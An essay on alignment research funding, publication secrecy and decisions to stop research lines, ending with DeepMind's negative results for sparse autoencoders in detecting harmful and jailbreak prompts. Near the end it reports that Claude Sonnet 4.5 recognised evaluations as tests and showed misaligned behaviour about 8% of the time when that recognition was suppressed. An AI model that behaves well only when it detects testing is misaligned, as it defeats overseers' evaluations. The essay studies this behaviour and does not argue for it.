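The researchers gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators, then compared how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, appointment as an investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number that reached the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had written before, which suggests they took bigger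 risks. The two groups did equally well for about three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five, so a three-year grant would have ended before the difference appeared.

The institute ended only 15.5% of appointments at the first review. With the usual five-year term, roughly 85% of investigators therefore get ten years of funding. Someone on yearly grants with an 80% chance of renewal each time would have a 13% chance of getting the nine renewals needed to last as long ($0.8^9$).

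But the money did not keep these scientists on one subject. After their appointment, their papers shared fewer keywords with their earlier work than the prize winners' papers did with theirs. Some had probably dropped one line of research to start another, as the institute encourages. Long funding of this kind protects a researcher's career, but it keeps a particular line of research going only if the researcher still wants to pursue it.

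A determined scientist can sometimes keep a line of research going on short grants. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway, had convincing results within four years and later shared a Nobel prize for the work. By his own account, the funding would have ended abruptly if the results had come too late.

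The Howard Hughes comparison was not an experiment, since selection committees chose the investigators for their promise, and no weighting can fully correct for that. Appointment also brought more money, detailed feedback and freedom to change direction, so the effect of grant length alone is unclear. Per dollar, the investigators published no more papers than the scientists on NIH grants. Everyone the institute appointed already had tenure or was on track for it, so the study shows what a long grant adds to a university post, but not whether it could replace one.

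In a survey experiment, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked a representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants of random size and length would change their plans. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. If this holds in practice, job security and long grants work best together, which counts against the idea that one can replace the other. The effects were small, though, and respondents would give up very little money for a longer grant.

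Researchers complain about short grants. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* reports that most of those who mentioned the length of funding in their comments saw it as a danger to good science, and one said it can be hard to continue a line of research. A senior scientist in the Netherlands disagreed, saying that the pressure to show results makes people work harder and helps long lines of research in the end.

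### How concentrated alignment funding is

Alignment research has far more money in 2026 than it had three years ago, but one organisation supplies most of it. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, a little over 70% of the roughly $550 million from all the funders it lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $35 million, or about 6%. These estimates are rough, count some money twice and include policy work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

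For 2026, the bulletin projects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, about 56% of the total, and $30 million from Tallinn's fund, less than 2%. The $1 billion figure is doubtful because Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically. If that giving stayed at $400 million and other funders gave as projected, Coefficient Giving's share would be about a third. Most of the money it directs still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

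A list of funders can look more varied than it is. A better test, proposed in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left, and often no one could. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is slightly larger than the combined total of the 89 grants Tallinn's fund made in 2025.

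Dependence on one large funder can affect research even if that funder never refuses a grant. Lewars recalls strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The essay also gives objections to having more large funders: they would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, might pay for the same work twice, and would give a harmful project more chances of finding one enthusiastic backer. Lewars takes the last objection seriously but thinks it supports having a handful of big funders, since a single one has no peer to check it. Lewars advises donors and runs a fund, and says readers should discount the argument accordingly.

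FAR.AI, the nonprofit that works on projects too big for most academics, is probably the best example of a group with several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for its 2025 commitments: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI says that having several funders will help it withstand changes in the funding environment and build programmes that outlast a single funding cycle.

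The five funders are not all independent of one another, because Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences have both also given money to the AI Safety Fund. The calculation for two funders also assumed that either could pay for everything. But the average grant from Tallinn's fund in 2025 was about $390,000, little over 1% of what FAR.AI raised. If Coefficient Giving left, the others might keep a few projects going but could hardly support the more than 30 researchers FAR.AI plans to employ. The same overlap will affect individual grantees, because Lightcone Commons, the successor to much of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking, began with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

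New donors may soon reduce Coefficient Giving's dominance. Stan reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies going public, and Chen notes that Anthropic had done so by late November. Newly rich employees will make their own funding decisions, so a refusal by one funder should matter less. But an AI crash would probably shrink their wealth along with that of existing donors. One person Chen consulted thought this might be tolerable, because funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled.

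### The transfer of the AI Safety Fund

A line of research can also depend on an intermediary that manages donors' money. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. A nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies had founded, took over the fund.

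The fund continued after losing its original manager, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to eleven recipients, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research. But the transfer put the Forum, which AI companies founded, in charge of choosing grantees, including those who look for faults in the companies' products. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems. This narrower focus may be due to the change of manager or to having less money left. Either way, a researcher in the third year of a slow theoretical programme has little reason to apply.

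### Short grants and the Alignment Project

Several recent programmes offer large sums for short periods. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, offers up to $1 million for one to two years. Even with two-year grants, a line of research would need two renewals to last five years. If each renewal had an 80% chance, it would have a 64% chance of getting both, and a one-off call may not offer renewal.

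Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the total later rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. At launch, the institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* to keep their costs in proportion to a project of four to six months. Some projects may well run longer, since £1 million would be hard to spend in that time. A line of research that depended on six-month grants would need nine renewals to last five years, and if each renewal had an 80% chance, it would have a 13% chance of lasting that long.

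The project has sixteen named backers, including the AI safety bodies of three governments, two charitable funders and several AI companies. They share one selection process, so they are in effect one funder to a grantee. Pooling makes the fund larger and saves researchers from writing sixteen applications, but it gives them only one chance of approval.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants from *The Alignment Project*, it said that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. In a later notice, it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Any team that had planned its next year around a second round has to find other funding, however good its results were.

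The way a funder pays can matter as much as the length of the grant. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance says that its Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. A university can easily cover a month's salaries until the payment arrives, but a new nonprofit with three staff and no reserves may not be able to, so the same grant on the same terms is safer at the university.

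### What long funding has not prevented

The 2024 Graveyard is a rough test of the view that most research lines end for lack of money. None of its six entries is known to have ended because a funder withdrew. OpenAI and MIRI ended work they could have kept paying for, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute after barring it from fundraising, and David Krueger, who led a group at Cambridge, left the university. A longer grant would have changed little in these cases unless it had also let the researchers take the money elsewhere.

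Few long grants let researchers take their funding to another institution without conditions. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds "people, not projects", but it required investigators who changed institutions during their first appointment to resign that appointment, in order to prevent bidding wars between universities.

The Graveyard, however, contains no independent grantees, who are the researchers most likely to stop for lack of money. Richard Möhn stopped after two funders turned him down. A five-year grant might have kept him in the field, though perhaps not on a single problem. The case for longer grants is therefore strongest for people without an employer. In companies and well-funded institutes, most recorded endings came from decisions that money could not have reversed.

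## Whether outsiders can take up unfinished work

Longer grants would not have saved Superalignment or the Future of Humanity Institute, because OpenAI and Oxford chose to close them. A line of research can still continue after such a closure if other people take it up. On one view, openness therefore matters more than a stable team, because it lets outsiders read, check and extend the work.

The opposing view is that knowledge of a research line is held mostly by the people who work on it. A paper seldom records which ideas looked promising and failed, and a newcomer may need a year to work out what a member of the team could have explained in an afternoon. Publishing research also doesn't ensure that outsiders will want to continue it. Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, but for years she and Appel did most of the work on it. MIRI's agent foundations research was largely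 public when the institute parted with the team, yet no other institute took it over.

Both views are probably partly right. Outsiders can hardly continue work they can't read, but reading it is often not enough.

### What a successor needs

Debate research includes a good example of outsiders building on earlier work. Barnes and Christiano published the obfuscated arguments problem, a failure of their own method. A group at other organisations later proposed a remedy, and three outsiders corrected its main theorem. This was possible because the problem was precise enough for anyone to recognise a solution, and the proof was available to check.

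Continuing an experiment requires the code, the data and the model itself, as well as the paper. OpenAI released code for repeating its weak-to-strong experiments on open models, but outsiders still could not retrain GPT-4. In Communications of the ACM, Bagchi writes that academic work on language models would have moved very slowly without the trained models that Meta, Google and Mistral gave away. Adapting one of these models costs a small fraction of what training one from scratch does. But successors then depend on the companies, because outside research would slow down if they stopped releasing such models, even if every paper remained free to read.

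Negative results are probably the hardest of these to get. If a team tries six methods and publishes only the one that works, its successors are likely to try some of the other five again. A researcher whose project has just closed has little reason to spend a month writing up what went wrong, and the employer has even less reason to pay for it.

The homes differ in how much of this material they release:

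| Home | What it usually releases | What tends to stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| University | Papers, theses, proofs, often code | Failed attempts, and what students know about unfinished projects |
| Nonprofit | Whatever its leaders choose: regular updates from ARC, very little from MIRI's 2017 programme | Whatever its leaders hold back |
| Company | Papers that pass internal review, sometimes code and open models | Its leading models, internal tools, some unflattering or commercially useful results |
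| Independent grant | Forum posts and some papers | Ideas that the researcher never wrote up or never made precise |

Outsiders can take up unfinished work most easily when it comes from universities, mainly because students and professors need publications for their careers. But universities are not much better than nonprofits, AI companies or independent grantees at recording failures, since a thesis chapter on a method that didn't work rarely helps anyone get a job.

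### Forum posts

Usually nobody can stop independent researchers from publishing, but many of them publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where an idea can attract fifty comments in a week and then have no further effect.

Forums have the advantage of quick, detailed replies, and a post can describe a half-finished or failed idea. In *2018 Update*, a long account of MIRI's plans, Soares (2018) complains that AI has no academic venue for a result of the form "we used to be confused about this and are now slightly less so". Such a result usually sounds obvious once stated, so it makes a poor conference paper.

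A conference paper has to state its claim in terms a stranger can assess, while a forum post can rely on ten earlier posts and a private vocabulary. Doctoral students also get little credit for testing a forum post. According to Transformer, when David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is reasonable while the group exists, but it is a poor one for anyone who hopes a stranger will continue the work in five years.

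The forums also put some academics off. They host posts on transhumanism and other subjects far from machine learning, and Krueger has warned that established researchers can come away thinking the writers are confident and ignorant. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. The separation also leads to duplicated work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods.

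It is hard to measure how often people cite or test ideas from forum posts, because citation indexes mostly cover papers and a post may influence someone who never mentions it. Taking up these ideas can also require extra work. Lang, Jenner and Chan had to restate and prove parts of Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda before they could criticise it properly. For most posts, no reader is willing to do that. Kosoy and her colleagues did more of this work themselves by proving theorems that learning theorists could referee, and a team of fifteen has since built an agent based on their theory.

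### Two natural experiments in biology

Alignment research is too young to show how much access increases follow-on work, but economists have measured this in biology. The best discoveries attract both more sharing and more follow-on work, so simply comparing shared discoveries with unshared ones would mislead. Two studies dealt with this by looking at materials that became easier to obtain some time after the discovery.

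In their 2011 paper *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied public collections of living materials such as cell cultures. These collections check that cultures are correctly labelled, keep them alive and send samples to any qualified laboratory for a fee. Furman and Stern looked at cases where a whole private collection moved to the American Type Culture Collection, a large public one, because, for example, a grant ended or a scientist changed jobs. For papers already published about those materials, they compared citations before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved.

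The comparison matters because citations usually fall as a paper ages. Suppose, in an invented example, that papers about the transferred cultures go from four citations a year to six, while similar papers fall from four to three. Without the transfer, citations to the first group would presumably have fallen to three as well, so the transfer doubled them. In the actual study, the transfer raised citations by more than half on the lower estimates and more than doubled them on the higher ones.

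*Of Mice and Academics*, by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016), looked at legal restrictions on genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to Cre-lox, a technology that lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues of a mouse, and to the technology behind the OncoMouse, which is prone to cancer. DuPont restricted how scientists could share the mice and wanted a share of the revenue from products resulting from the research. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that let academics use and share the mice on much easier terms.

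Murray and colleagues compared citations to papers on these mice with citations to papers on laboratory mice that the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research grew significantly more for the newly opened mice. Much of the growth came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with the mice before, and from new directions of research. A line of research needs this kind of work if its original group has gone.

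In both cases, anyone with a library could already read the papers. Only access to the cells and the mice changed, and that made a large difference. The closest equivalents in alignment are model weights and working code. The collections Furman and Stern studied also checked and maintained their materials, which a company or a departing student doesn't do by leaving old code online.

Neither study shows that openness saves a line of research that would otherwise have ended. Citations rise when people mention a discovery, whether or not they continue its original programme, and biology has far more laboratories than alignment research that might take up a neglected material. A reader needs only the proof to take up theoretical work, so secrecy about the ideas probably hinders it more than any limit on materials.

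### MIRI's unpublished research

MIRI took secrecy about ideas further than any other nonprofit in the field. In 2017 it began a programme to find new foundations for *optimisation*, the process by which a machine searches for good solutions. Modern AI does this by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. The result is hard to understand, and MIRI hoped to find a method that people could understand and aim from the start. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them.

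Soares gave several reasons besides the danger of helping others build more powerful AI. One was that MIRI thought little time was left, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes a lot of it. Soares compared the research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who had good intuitions about electricity and magnetism but spread them over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

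Another reason for the policy was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that an insight about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and several reported flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone agreed in advance to keep the discussion private. The policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

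Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money because outsiders could not judge the work, and it would lose feedback from researchers elsewhere. It would also be less able to collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, which Soares called "a real cost and not worth dismissing". On balance, Soares still expected research to go significantly faster.

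Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, found it useful that someone had tried secrecy, if only because it would produce evidence about the consequences. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This evidence was hard to interpret because Soares did not blame the secrecy and did not know whether they had carried the project out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

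The failure is therefore better evidence of what happens after secret research fails than of whether secrecy makes it fail. Depending on which of the three explanations they accepted, a successor would try again with better engineers, wait, or look for another theory. Several people at MIRI still had hope for the theory, and some staff tried to rescue the work, but outsiders could not. The programme had been the largest focus of MIRI, which spent about $7.4 million in 2020, yet outsiders got little from it except a general description and the news that it had not worked.

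MIRI's public research from the same years fared better. The 2020 update highlighted two pieces that other people have since used, Garrabrant's framework for describing agents and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), an employee said that, in their personal view, many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The dates suggest that this push was the last phase of the private programme or whatever followed it.

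This comparison holds the institute constant, but the public work may have been better, or better suited to publication. MIRI warned that it was unrepresentative. The Faraday comparison also supports the other side, because Maxwell could produce the equations thanks to being able to read Faraday's work long before anyone had tidied it up.

### Publication limits at AI companies

Companies have more commercial reasons for secrecy. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products.

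In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes that report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said the company had held back results that showed its own models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its teams could still publish under the updated policies, and a person close to the company told the newspaper that it did not block papers on security flaws.

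A six-month delay would matter little to a research line that lasts ten years, unless the team dissolved in the meantime and nobody was left to publish the paper. Permanently suppressing weak results is worse, because successors often need to know about those failures. DeepMind has still published a lot of alignment research since the change, including its experiment on debate training and its reasons for moving away from ambitious interpretability.

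OpenAI's best-documented dispute concerned its economic research. Tom Cunningham, who studied AI's economic effects there, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Miles Brundage gave a related reason for leaving in 2024, saying that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output that it was hard to publish on every subject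 that seemed important.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar at the company than claims about its downsides. If so, OpenAI's published alignment work probably makes its methods look somewhat better than they are, and outsiders who build on them may be slow to discover the faults. These cases do not show, however, that OpenAI suppressed a technical alignment result.

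Restrictions can also apply to people after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a discussion among dozens of DeepMind employees about contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the ban is for life, but Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. Staff want it to amend the old contracts too. A former team member is often a successor's best guide, and even an unenforced clause might make that person reluctant to explain why a method failed.

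In late 2026 some companies were giving outsiders conditional access. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, office space and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*, 2026). Another person said the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones a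 reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Both companies disputed part of this account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential material and that evaluators are free to tell readers if the cuts were extensive.

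A group with the formal right to publish may still leave things out. METR, a nonprofit, admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. A university group that works only with open models has no such relationship to protect, but it also can't examine what METR examined.

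### When secrecy is worth the cost

The risk that alignment research might help people build dangerous AI sooner is a better argument for secrecy than trade secrets. Soares illustrated this risk with two pieces of mathematics. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. Publishing it could make calculations safer but never faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A researcher with a new theory of how machines pursue goals may not know for years whether it is more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

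Publication is also irreversible, which favours waiting, since withheld results can still be released later. Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing results with a few trusted groups first. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company that publishes less is protecting its lead or protecting the public.

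The cost in follow-on work depends on how likely the team is to finish by itself. Let $q$ be the chance that it does, and $r$ the chance that outsiders with access to the work would finish it if the team did not. The chance that somebody finishes is then

$$q + (1-q)\,r$$

with publication, and only $q$ without it. In an invented example with $r = 0.3$, publishing raises the chance from 90% to 93% for a team that is very likely to succeed, and from 10% to 37% for a team that probably won't. Secrecy therefore costs most for long shots in small groups that might close, which describes a good deal of alignment theory. A defender of MIRI could answer that $r$ was close to zero, because hardly anyone outside shared its interests. That may have been true in 2018, but a policy of publishing little also makes it harder for such people to appear.

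Soares acknowledged that the later a group releases its results, the less time others have to use them and the more likely they are to duplicate the work. Waiting also makes the group less able to release its results at all, which the formula doesn't account for. People who remember what the private notes mean need months to turn them into something a stranger can follow, and once those people have moved on, opening the files may not be enough. A group that keeps dangerous methods secret can limit this loss by publishing the problem and the harmless failures as it goes, and by giving the rest to another group it trusts while its own staff can still answer questions.

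## Who decides to stop, and when stopping is right

Handing a line of research to outsiders makes sense only if someone should still be working on it. One view is that funders and employers should nearly always let a line continue, because nobody can tell in its third year whether it will produce useful results in its tenth. For example, Mario Capecchi's reviewers advised against the gene-altering project that later led to a Nobel prize.

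The opposing view is that a line of research should survive only if it deserves to, and that an institution that never stops anything wastes its researchers' time. Suppose an institute puts 20 researchers on ten ideas, two to each, and only two of the ideas turn out to be good. If it never ends a project, 16 researchers will keep working on the other eight. Alignment has few experienced researchers, so that would be a serious loss.

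People who agree that some lines of research should end can still disagree about who should have the right to stop them. The researcher knows the work best but has the most to lose by admitting that it failed. An employer or funder can compare the work with other uses of the money, but may end it for reasons unrelated to its merits.

### When an employer should choose the work

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents an economic model of when scientists should choose their own work and when an employer should choose for them. In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product, such as a drug. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the idea to the next stage, or an alternative one, which won't. Scientists find out which they would enjoy more only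 after they have seen the idea. A university lets them choose, while a firm makes them take the practical approach and has to pay them for the lost freedom.

Let $p$ be the chance that the practical approach succeeds and $V$ the value of success. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a scientist prefers the practical approach anyway, and $z$ the cost to a scientist of having to do the less attractive work. If $R$ is what the scientist could earn in another profession, a university pays $R$ and a firm pays $R + (1-\alpha)z$. With one scientist, the expected gains are

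$$\text{firm: } pV - R - (1-\alpha)z, \qquad \text{university: } \alpha pV - R.$$

The firm's gain exceeds the university's by $(1-\alpha)(pV - z)$, so the firm is the better place for the research only when $pV$ is greater than $z$. With $p = 0.5$ and $z = 2$, that means $V$ must be greater than 4. If success is worth 3, making a reluctant scientist do the practical work gains 1.5 on average and costs 2. If success is worth 10, the average gain rises to 5 and the firm should decide.

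In the paper, $V$ is the value of the finished product, but the same rule applies to earlier stages if $V$ is replaced by the value of reaching the next stage, which is smaller the further the idea is from completion. Suppose the product is worth 20, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $R$ is zero, so a firm pays a wage of 1. An idea with one stage left is worth $0.5 \times 20 - 1 = 9$ to a firm, and one with two stages left is worth $0.5 \times 9 - 1 = 3.5$. Since 3.5 is below the threshold of 4, all stages before the last two belong in a university. Aghion and colleagues prove that the best order, university first and then firm, never reverses, even if some stages are much harder than others.

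They also show that a firm taking over too soon can make a product less likely to be finished. In an example with eight stages and a 10% chance of success for each scientist at each stage, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and gives the product a 7.8% chance of being finished. If a firm takes over as soon as it can make any profit, after one stage, the chance falls to 4.4%. At a firm's wages, it is worth hiring only about two scientists for the second stage.

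In this model, a university can be the better home for a line of research because it costs less, even though the work is more likely to continue in a firm. A lone university scientist moves the idea forward with probability $\alpha p$, compared with $p$ in a firm, because the university scientist may switch to something more interesting.

Wandering off can also be useful. In another version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes starts new lines of research, so the firm should take over only when $pV$ exceeds $z$ plus the expected value of those lines. If that value is 1, the switch in the example moves from $V = 4$ to $V = 6$. A firm would neglect these lines because they are too far from a payoff to justify its wages.

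### Results that nobody would buy

The firm in the model aims only to make money, but many alignment results have no market value. A proof that a training method is safe might matter a great deal to the public but earn the researchers' employer nothing.

Suppose a result is worth 10 to society and 1 to the company that could produce it, with $p$ and $z$ as before. For society, $pV$ is 5, so someone should direct scientists to work on it. For the company, $pV$ is only 0.5, so it will direct them to something else, and a university won't direct them at all. The work therefore needs an employer that can give orders and values the result for its own sake, which is roughly what a nonprofit institute is supposed to be.

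Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can promise freedom partly because their administrators don't share in any profits and so have little reason to supervise scientists closely. A nonprofit can evidently be as directive as a firm, though, and their model doesn't include that case. MIRI's leaders had no profits to share either, but they cared about the outcome and directed the institute's work firmly enough to end its agent foundations research.

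The wage assumption also fits alignment poorly. The paper cites Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which suggests that scientists give up 20% to 30% of their salary for more freedom. The gap between a doctoral stipend and an AI company's salary is far larger, and the company also offers access to its models. For someone who wants to study those models, $z$ could be zero or negative, and $p$ may be higher at the company than anywhere else.

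The usual reason for a good decision to stop is that someone works on an idea for a year and discovers that it is worse than it looked. This can't happen in the model because everyone knows $p$ and $V$ from the start, which is its most important limitation for the question of when to stop.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In alignment, the best-documented decision about stopping a line of research is the one Google DeepMind's interpretability team made in 2025 about sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features people can interpret. In its April 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

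For months, the team Nanda leads judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the original activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score was useful for. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team then looked for a practical task to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, the method should already make something new possible.

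The team chose the task of detecting when a user asks a model for help with something harmful. The simple method was a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The rival method used the same kind of classifier on only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, since it could use every detail of the activations. But they expected the few-feature version to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

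To test this, they trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tried them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The test used jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier with one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

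Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower with the further training. The autoencoder was therefore discarding some of the information the classifier needed.

The method did help with one thing, which was finding a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, it found a feature that seemed to respond to question marks. The feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because the harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison. The fixes probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns.

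### The reasons for stopping

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result was enough to justify changing course, so they also relied on other groups' poor results in using autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where they clearly beat simple alternatives. Much of the field's investment in autoencoders had rested on the hope that they would transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely.

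They also cited *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested the method on a wide range of classification tasks. Even where autoencoders seemed promising, such as finding flaws in a dataset, simpler methods gave similar results. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the findings had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier report on the project. The study is good evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote it, belong to the DeepMind team.

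The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. It said it might return to them if it found an important and tractable research direction or if someone made progress on the method's main faults. In the meantime, it planned to study models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason in writing, and how further training changes a model internally.

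A later case at Anthropic strengthened the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. The DeepMind team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic researchers suppressed this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this best by using the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, which worked at least as well as anything from an autoencoder.

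### Objections and later work

One commenter thought the test was unfair because the team had started with a human concept, harmful intent. A linear probe is close to ideal for finding a concept people have already labelled. An autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own concepts, which may differ slightly from people's. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it would refuse a request. Smith and colleagues had already conceded that harmful intent might not be a simple concept to the model. But developers need to detect harmful requests, so if autoencoders can't isolate them, that still counts against the method in practice.

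Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that interpretability is most useful when no suitable labelled data exists. In one of Marks's earlier projects, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies relied on gender. Researchers can find the features for gender and remove them, even without examples that separate gender from profession. Marks admitted that a simple method of deleting words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since people could usually create the missing data with enough effort.

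The DeepMind team notes one study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. Nanda now says autoencoders are "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but do worse than simple methods when the researcher already has a concept to look for.

Others have continued the work, including Der and colleagues at Anthropic in June 2026. In its 2025 review, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people worked on sparse coding, the wider approach that includes autoencoders, and listed 44 publications. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 people for the approach that DeepMind's team adopted instead.

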